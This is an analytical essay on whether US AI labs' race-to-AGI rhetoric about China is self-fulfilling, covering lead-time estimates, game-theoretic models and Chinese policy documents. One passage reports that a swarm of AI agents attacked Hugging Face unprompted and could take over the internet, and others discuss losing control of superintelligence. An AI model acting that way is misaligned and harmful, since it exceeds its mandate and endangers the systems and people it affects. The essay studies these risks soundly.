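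Confirming this route would require evidence for both links. The second is easier to show, because governments often announce what they are retaliating against. The first would require records of officials who changed their minds after hearing from a lab, or draft rules with wording taken from a company. Evidence that officials had settled on a policy before the companies pressed for it would count against the route.

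### Chinese companies copy the goal

The idea of a race to AGI can also spread to China through the market. American labs say that AGI is close and that the first to build it will gain enormously. This attracts investors and researchers, and Chinese founders who want the same money and talent adopt the same goal. Once several large Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, the government may decide to back them.

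Some Chinese companies have adopted the goal of building superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues find that efforts aimed explicitly at it have multiplied, and they list Alibaba alongside Meta. They cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective.

A Chinese founder could copy OpenAI's goal without hearing any American talk of a race with China. ChatGPT's success did more to promote large AI models than any speech about national rivalry, and OpenAI would still have pursued AGI if Altman had never mentioned China. Announcements like Alibaba's therefore can't show whether race talk mattered. Investor pitches in which Chinese executives gave American talk of winning as the reason to pursue AGI would be better evidence, though still somewhat suspect, because Chinese executives can use a foreign threat to raise money just as American ones can.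 Evidence that Chinese founders chose AGI before the American talk began, or for reasons unrelated to it, would weaken the critics' case.

### Advocates of caution lose ground in China

People in China also disagree about how fast to develop AI and how strictly to regulate it. Someone in Beijing who favours stricter testing has to answer colleagues who say it will slow China down. American declarations of a race help those colleagues, who can ask why China should hold back when the United States says it intends to dominate.

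The evidence for this comes from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

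The remark is believable, but it comes from one unnamed person. A Chinese supporter of guardrails talking to an American visitor also has a reason to stress the harm done by American rhetoric, since the visitor might repeat the message at home. And the participant was complaining about a government plan. OpenAI had submitted suggestions for it, but the administration would probably have wanted dominance without them.

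Finding that opponents of caution in Beijing quoted American speeches about a race would not be enough to show that the speeches mattered, because those opponents could have cited the chip controls instead. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials had weakened or dropped a safety rule and given American race talk as a reason at the time. If Chinese regulators kept tightening their rules in the years when that talk was loudest, its effect was probably small.

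### Who gains from the warning

Sacks told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that any proposal can get through once someone ties it to China. Critics infer that companies warn of a race because the warning works. Werner says the companies might gain freedom from regulation, an advantage over domestic competitors, and profits from geopolitical conflict. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

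The critics' case can hold even if the speakers are sincere. Rendall and colleagues think some probably believe what they say, and Werner finds a deep conviction in Altman's and Amodei's early writings that AI is winner-take-all. She shares part of that belief, since she thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.

A speaker's stake in a claim affects how much we learn from hearing it, but not whether it is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing to AGI, then hears an AI company say that it is. The company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and, because the claim is good for business, 80% of the time if it were false. The official's estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%. If the speaker had nothing to gain, and would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true but only 10% of the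 time if it were false, the estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The company's stake means that its statement provides almost no evidence for the claim, but lowering the estimate below 20% would require evidence about China itself.

People with a stake don't always say what serves their interests, either. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang both pressed the US government to spend more on military AI. Yet in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, they warned that a race could push officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote the passage to support their case.

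### The missile gap

The critics' favourite precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a report to the American government claimed there was a missile gap, according to the timeline in *Are you really in a race?*. The fear had some basis, since the United States did not successfully test its own ICBM until a year later.

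Leading American experts came to believe that the Soviets had many more missiles than the United States and could use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) relies on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the RAND Corporation. By his account, a 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the Soviet lead, but the people in charge sidelined them. Meanwhile the United States had rushed to build ICBMs, which the Bulletin says hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

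This is a good example of a false belief about a rival changing what a country did. It fits Merton's definition less well, because the belief was that the Soviets were ahead, and the American build-up put them further behind. It better supports the critics' weaker charge, that alarm can speed up a rivalry and make it more dangerous.

The missile-gap analogy works better for claims about China that outsiders can't test, such as whether it has a secret AI programme or what its leaders intend. The Bulletin argues that software is harder to verify than weapons. It cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake advances in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match them. But outsiders can test many Chinese models for themselves, whereas nobody in 1958 could inspect a Soviet missile. The Bulletin was too dismissive in 2022 when it described some warnings of an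 "AI gap" as "frothier", citing American dominance in chips, research and talent. Four years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above most American models.

The Bulletin's other precedent, the atomic bomb, fits the critics' case less well. Many of the scientists who built the bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get there first, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Soviets also stole secrets from the American project, which helped them build their own bomb sooner. The Bulletin still says the scientists were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. A decision to race can rest on a false belief and still be reasonable when the danger is great and the intelligence is poor. Defenders of race talk can make the same argument about AI, but the argument commits them to finding out what China is doing and to changing course if the answer is reassuring.

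### Avoiding a provocation

Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race with China, because it could lose, start a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They want it to invest in safety research whether or not China cooperates, and to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing ways to keep AI under control would serve both sides and signal that the United States does not want a race.

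The comparison is imperfect because a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful, whereas methods for making AI do what people want can also make it more useful. Amadori and colleagues say one such method, training models on human feedback, made systems like ChatGPT possible. An ambitious rival might therefore welcome help with these methods and keep racing.

Werner allows that companies might reasonably try to spur policymakers to act if China were developing AI as fast as it could, with Beijing fully committed and Washington lagging. In August 2024, she judged that China was about a year behind. Her case against race talk therefore depends on the facts about China, and it could stop holding if those facts change.

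A bolder reply is that American racing might create the race, but the United States should do it anyway because it would win. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* grants that this is likely, since "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". But it argues that the lead might be a year, or two at most. Without a plan for what to do while China caught up, the United States would have gained a short head start and given itself a determined competitor.

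## The defenders' case that the rivalry is real and a lead buys safety

Defenders of race talk can accept much of the critics' evidence. Their case requires only that China was going to compete hard in AI for its own reasons, and that the world is safer if China comes second. It doesn't require China to have had a secret superintelligence programme in 2017, or even in 2023. Their most ambitious argument is that a lead makes AI itself safer, because a country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind.

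### Rivalry without the talk

Even Transformer, which is critical of race talk, says American fears of losing an AI race to China date from China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and accepts that some people who voice those fears have legitimate concerns. Altman made his claims to American officials in private that year, so his claims are unlikely to have influenced the plan.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, and that Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen the armed forces. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the congressional commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project, describes a "long-term strategic competition" in which a lead in key technologies tips the balance of power.

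American lab chiefs clearly did not invent the economic and military rivalry. But RAND also found that people in Beijing talk mainly about industrial uses of AI, while people in Washington sometimes talk about a race to AGI. The rivalry's age therefore doesn't show whether China would have joined a race to AGI on its own.

Defenders can reply that Beijing will work out what advanced AI can do by watching it, and doesn't need American executives to explain why it matters. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* calls the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

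This reply is stronger for 2026 than for the years when the talk began. Amodei himself writes that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way. A Chinese official who looked only at those models had little reason to expect AI to decide wars, and would have had to get that idea elsewhere. Officials also can't tell from the technology what its owners plan to do with it. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese Communist could not have learned of that hope from a model release.

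### The danger of a Chinese lead

A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if China gained it without racing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations. Aschenbrenner admitted in 2024 that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, so he argued from its record, including mass surveillance and the camps for Uyghurs. A government with that record might misuse a lead even if it had never planned to have one.

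Amodei made the military version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Chinese projects would either risk losing control of their AI or, if they avoided that, be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard agrees that the United States needs drones and cyber defences as good as China's. But he thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between building a better model and conquering a democracy, such as finding the minerals, building the factories, training the engineers and moving the drones to the war. He would accept a more specific warning, such as that Chinese AI could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This criticism seems unfair,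 since Amodei's passage covers both possibilities.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China neglect the risk of losing control of AI. Shultz accepts reports that China uses AI for censorship and "predictive policing". But Chinese police can do these things with models that are six months behind the best American ones. Repression inside China is a reason to worry about Chinese AI whoever is ahead, so the argument for an American lead has to rest mostly on the military danger.

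### What silence would achieve

In the deterrence model, silence would not restrain an ambitious China. The payoffs in the first table above show how likely Chinese ambition must be for racing to make sense to an American official. Suppose a frightened China copies whatever the United States does, and an ambitious China races regardless. Racing then yields 2 for the United States in either case, while restraint yields 4 against a frightened China and 0 against an ambitious one. If *q* is the probability that China is ambitious, restraint is worth 4(1 − *q*), and racing is better once *q* exceeds 1/2. For an official who fears permanent defeat, being left behind might be worth −6, as in the winner-take-all version. Restraint is then worth 4 − 10*q*, so a fairly modest suspicion of Chinese ambition, any *q* above 1/5, is enough to make racing better.

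This argument supports preparing better than it supports talking about a race. China would ignore the talk if it is ambitious and might react badly if it is frightened, so the talk does little good abroad. Any benefit has to come from persuading Washington to do something useful that it would not have done otherwise. The October 2022 chip controls came too early to be a good example, but defenders can argue more plausibly that the labs helped keep the controls in place when Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China.

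### From a quick lead to a slower frontier

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument that a lead buys safety. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* predicts that AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027, and that AI research will then speed up so much that superintelligence arrives about a year later, giving whoever has it a decisive strategic advantage. If a rival were two months behind at that point, nobody would want to stop and check whether the new systems were under control. *Situational Awareness* therefore calls for a "healthy lead", so that the leader could give up part of it to work on safety. Theft of the trained model would wipe out the lead, so Aschenbrenner also wanted far tighter security at the labs.

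*Against Aschenbrenner* replies that his account is "performative", meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Even so, the reasoning about safety could be right, because a lab with a rival close behind has less time for testing, no matter who persuaded the rival to join the race.

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei proposed an entente strategy for gaining a lead in AI and using it. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the offer. The plan thus included a deal that China would accept only after losing the competition.

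When DeepSeek's cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025, Amodei wrote in another essay that the chip controls had become more important. He argued that China might match the United States if it got millions of chips, but that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

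By January 2026 Amodei was asking democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he favored caution because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

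His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
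3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says pacing does not mean halting. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about how dangerous AI behaves from the models of the day. They can learn much from today's models, and he believes "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He adds that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead.

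### How much time the lead buys

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the limit Amodei himself puts on the plan, which is that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China.

80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind. Two other published estimates are narrower. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, but this isn't the same as the gap between the two countries, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but only on cybersecurity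 tasks.

If China kept its current pace, a one-year American slowdown would turn a 6.5-month lead into a 5.5-month deficit. ChinaTalk argues that this is too pessimistic because Chinese labs depend on American ones. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and read what American researchers publish. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, and a slower America would provide less of it.

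The table applies both estimates to slowdowns of different lengths. A slowdown of 12 months means American labs reach a given level of ability 12 months later than they otherwise would have.

| American slowdown | China keeps its present pace (6.5 months behind) | China gets no more help from following (13.5 months behind) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | US ahead by 0.5 months | US ahead by 7.5 months |
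| 12 months | China ahead by 5.5 months | US ahead by 1.5 months |
| 24 months | China ahead by 17.5 months | China ahead by 10.5 months |

The right-hand column is close to a best case for the United States. Chinese labs could still learn from models that American labs have already released, and from new ones as long as the Americans stayed ahead. Even in this near-best case, the lead barely covers one extra year and falls far short of two. Slowing down gradually gives the same amount of extra time. If American labs worked at half speed while China kept its pace, a 6.5-month lead would last 13 months, but the labs would gain only 6.5 months of extra time.

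Delaying the release of finished models would reduce the American lead less than slowing their development. ChinaTalk supposes that following American labs saves Chinese labs about six months. If that is right, and American labs held each new model back for six extra months of testing, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. But this is not what Amodei means by pacing, since the labs would keep building more capable models privately.

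Amodei also wants a longer lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, his essay asked for a crackdown on smuggling, an end to unauthorised distillation and better security at the labs, in addition to the limits on chips.

It isn't clear how much more time the chip controls can add to the American lead. The United States already has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, by 80,000 Hours' count, but leads by only six and a half months. Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that America would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so American labs could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. Likewise, China should lose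 less than half its progress if it lost half its chips. Measures that make American work harder to copy may therefore do more for the lead than further cuts in chip sales.

### Who would spend the lead

A lead improves safety only if whoever has it uses it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, though she thinks the implicit one is "the further the better." Chinese models have consistently lagged over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. A larger lead won't remove that fear if the fear doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

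David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Defenders of pacing use a similar estimate, but Sacks took it as a reason to hurry. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to Amodei on similar grounds and agrees with Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins.

Competition between American labs, which are rarely more than a few months apart, makes it harder for them to use the lead over China to slow down for safety. Amodei therefore needs limits that apply to all of them, and government support for those limits. The companies' warnings about China may have made that support harder to get, because an official who has heard for years that America must win no matter what will be suspicious of a proposal to slow down.

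### A plan that needs Beijing

The lead probably won't cover a year or two, so most of the extra time has to come from China slowing down as well. Amodei's plan therefore depends partly on how Beijing reacts to his words, whether or not they are true. If calling China a grave danger makes its leaders less willing to coordinate, he will get less of the time he is asking for. Chinese state media have already called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

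Shultz complains that Amodei is inflaming tensions with the country the United States most needs to work with on AI safety. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci adds that the wording may harden opinion in the West. He cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. He allows that Amodei may be right about China and that his case for export controls may be sound. But he recommends talking less about democracy and autocracy and more about what both sides could lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in their arms talks.

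Amodei's answer seems to be that China will cooperate when it is in its interest, and that American strength helps. He told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for making biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. This argument has some merit, because a country that expects to win a race has little reason to agree to stop it, and China might expect to win if American labs slowed down alone.

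Leverage works only if the other side gets something for giving in, and a slowdown that keeps the chip limits would leave China in second place. A stronger American position makes refusing worse for China but doesn't by itself improve the offer. The 2024 entente at least promised a share of the benefits.

Others think the wording matters less than Beijing's own view of the danger. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wants to make China "properly scared" of AI, so that it slows down for its own sake. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, the security analysts Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect a deal only after an AI disaster that kills people. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says the technology to verify a Chinese pause does not yet exist.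 ChinaTalk expresses the least concern about Beijing's reaction. If slowing down shrinks the lead less than people think, the United States could regulate its own labs without an agreement, though the figures in the table suggest this would work for months rather than years.

### The trap in a large lead

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify racing for a lead imply that a race would be disastrous. It grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

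The first danger is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see three situations in which China might not attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. A lead long enough for safety work may therefore also provoke an attack.

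They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly came into direct military conflict with the leader. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. China could keep up less violently through theft, but that would also use up the American lead.

Defenders can point out that the Soviet Union did not attack the United States between 1945 and 1949, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. But Stalin had no nuclear deterrent to lose, and his spies were helping him catch up. The present lead of six or seven months is also probably too short and too uncertain to look like a last chance to act. The longer lead that supporters of the lead argument want would be less reassuring.

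The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that nobody else can keep up, which is also when researchers have the least time to find new ways of controlling it. The third danger is that an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the United States as well as China, and a project built in secret and in haste would have few checks on it.

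Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. (The table in the paper seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but this order follows from its text.) With these payoffs, restraint is better unless the chance that the other side will race exceeds 8/9, so even poor verification would be enough to justify restraint.

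The result depends on rating being left behind only one point worse than racing together. If being left behind were rated −50, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 7. Katzke and Futerman keep the gap small because they think a race would threaten national survival too. A defender who thinks American labs would probably keep control of their AI will choose a number closer to −50.

Another of their examples is more favorable to the defenders. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. But restraint becomes safer if an agreement with inspections can bring the 20% below 10%, which inspectors can achieve without being certain of anything.

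They are hopeful about inspection because they think a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and would be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. The second assumption looks less safe now than when they wrote in December 2024. According to Amodei, companies across the industry are using AI to build better AI, and the same companies sell their models to the public. An inspector might therefore have to distinguish forbidden research from a lab's ordinary work.

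A defender can escape the trap by denying that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and conclude that there is less to gain from racing. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and think that a race would increase the risk of nuclear war and make safety research less effective. They prefer cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues including Dung, uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

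A defender can still say that an advantage short of domination is worth having, as Bauschard's example of an undetectable cyberattack suggests. But a limited advantage justifies good defences and some limits on chips more easily than it justifies rushing to build superintelligence. Amodei's position in September 2026 is closer to this more limited approach than his entente proposal was, since he no longer wants the democracies to scale up as quickly as they can. He still wants their lead to be "as large as possible", and that is the part of his plan the trap applies to.

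## Whether China is racing to build AGI

The first of Merton's conditions depends on whether China's government was already racing to build AGI when American AI companies began talking about a race. A government can spend heavily on AI without racing to build AGI, so it helps to decide what would count as evidence of racing before looking at any.

### What a state race would look like

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. Under its proposal, the government would sign multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give those companies' orders priority with suppliers. Garrison Lovely complained that the Commission offered no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and his complaint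 is hard to rebut. The public evidence at the time consisted of an ambiguous phrase from a 2023 leadership meeting, some local programmes, a study of research papers and the stated hopes of a few founders.

A Chinese government racing to build AGI would probably pool the country's scarce AI chips in a few huge clusters and fund a central project. It would keep the work secret and stop its best researchers from travelling. Its leaders would describe AGI as urgent, at least to the officials responsible for building it. Subsidies for chipmakers or AI start-ups are weak evidence of a race, because a government that only wanted better factories would offer them too.

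### What Beijing has asked for

China's government published its fullest account of its aims for AI, the AI+ Initiative, in August 2025. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, told every ministry and province to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but does not define the rate. It expects China to be a "smart society" by 2035. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy, which would be a far bigger undertaking than getting people to use AI agents and smart devices.

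Most of the initiative's tasks are practical, such as using AI in crop breeding, elder care, job training and municipal paperwork. Two items would also suit an AGI programme, one on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and one on new model designs and cheaper training. But the State Council also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work, and it wants Chinese developers to share models, tools and datasets with the world. Transformer observes that the initiative does not mention AGI, which fits the rest of the document.

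China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and which sets policy until 2030, does mention AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. The mention is one clause, "exploring pathways towards AGI development", at the end of a sentence that also encourages work on agents, robots and swarm intelligence. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the verb "exploring" implies neither a deadline nor confidence in any one method. The same analysis reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds that they emphasise putting AI to productive use, whereas the previous plan treated AI mainly as a research field. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that AGI got less than half a sentence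 in 140 pages and speculates that the drafters did not understand the term. Whether or not they did, such a brief mention does not look like the launch of a crash programme.

Other parts of the plan sound more competitive. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, and Janes reports that the armed forces are to move towards "intelligentised" warfare. Beijing is clearly competing in the economic and military contests, but neither passage is about AGI.

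China's leaders have not sounded hurried either. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping asked for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He also told officials to emphasise applications, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads a new science and technology commission, said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". Earlier, after Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, regulators made the company wait months for permission to release it to the public. The delay is stronger evidence than Ding's reassurance to foreigners because it involved a real sacrifice, holding back a national champion's answer to ChatGPT.

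### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term translated as "AGI" in the Five-Year Plan is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can therefore mean AI that matches humans at most mental work, or just AI that does many jobs rather than only one, such as recognising faces. Chinese officials also use *tongyong* for large language models that aren't limited to one industry. A follow-up to the AI+ Initiative promotes three to five such models for use in manufacturing, and translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, render the word there as "general purpose".

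The ambiguity matters most for a meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term China's top leaders had not used before. In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The Believer argues that human-level AI was all anyone was talking about that spring, so the leaders must have discussed it.

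The Skeptic points out that a couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. It said the general kind could do multiple tasks and was still in its "early stages". The industry ministry then invited funding applications under the same label, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described would have data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about a hundredth as many as in a large American cluster. The Skeptic has the stronger argument here, because Chinese officials learn what a Politburo phrase requires of them from party newspapers and ministries.

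Translation also affects how long China seems to have wanted AGI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* dates the aim to the government's 2017 AI plan. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* agrees that the 2017 plan set a distant research goal, and argues that it had become explicit policy by 2025. It cites local AGI programmes from 2020 onwards and a Shanghai document that divided AGI into subfields. A commenter on the forum post about the Five-Year Plan prefers to translate the term as "general-purpose" in the 2017 plan too. If the term is read that way throughout, China's record would look like ordinary technology policy that took up chatbots in 2023, rather than nearly a decade of steadily pursuing AGI.

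Some Chinese writers have been less ambiguous. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who runs a state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* about a transition from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. The Believer is right that this sounds like race talk, but it was one scientist's article, and a laboratory director has his own reasons for wanting the state to see AI as strategic.

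### Money and chips

The amounts below come from ChinaTalk, except the last, which comes from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by the China analyst Kyle Chan.

| Who is spending, and on what | US dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, on cloud and AI hardware (three years from 2025) | 17.5 billion |
| Bank of China, on the whole AI industry (five years from 2025) | 28 billion |
| Google, on all capital investment (2024) | 52.6 billion |
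| Microsoft, on all capital investment (2024) | 75.6 billion |
| Amazon, on all capital investment (2024) | 77.8 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together, on AI (announced for 2026) | 650 billion |

The Bank of China is state-owned, so its programme comes closest to a government AGI fund, but it only loosely resembles one. The bank will finance chips, data centres, robots, low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models, and state banks tend to avoid speculative bets. An earlier national AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

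The table can mislead because the American money in it is corporate. Washington never set up the Manhattan Project that the Commission wanted, so by the same test the American government wasn't running a state race either. Alibaba is a fairer match for Amazon. Its planned annual spending was about a ninth of the four American companies' 2026 average. Even then, a small budget may reflect what a company can afford rather than what it wants to spend. Chan attributes Chinese companies' focus on efficiency partly to their having less money and to American chip controls, which keep them from competing on computing power.

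China's use of the chips it can get is better evidence of what it wants. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000 chips each. But their owners spread them over many smaller data centres, and many sat underused. Nobody with the power to pool them had done so by early 2025.

After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would surely have bought every chip it could. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long contest and sees dependence on American suppliers as the greater danger.

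### What the labs want

Some Chinese founders say openly that they want AGI. Their ambition is on the same scale as that of American companies, but their aim is commercial. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has talked of planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, also wants AGI, which he defines as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasons that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry.

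In early 2025, the Chinese companies pursuing AGI had little funding for such an ambitious goal. Zhipu had raised $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek relied on its parent company, High-Flyer, and Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Others in the industry doubted the goal itself. Robin Li of Baidu said that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu had dismissed its advocates as "delusional", though after DeepSeek's success he said that it was "almost making me believe in AGI".

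That success also brought Liang meetings with Xi and with the premier, Li Qiang. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the hardware makers Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got better seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and the premier reportedly discussed the government's annual work report. In the final report, the government promised AI+, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with AI in them, but not a national push towards AGI, whether or not Liang had asked for one.

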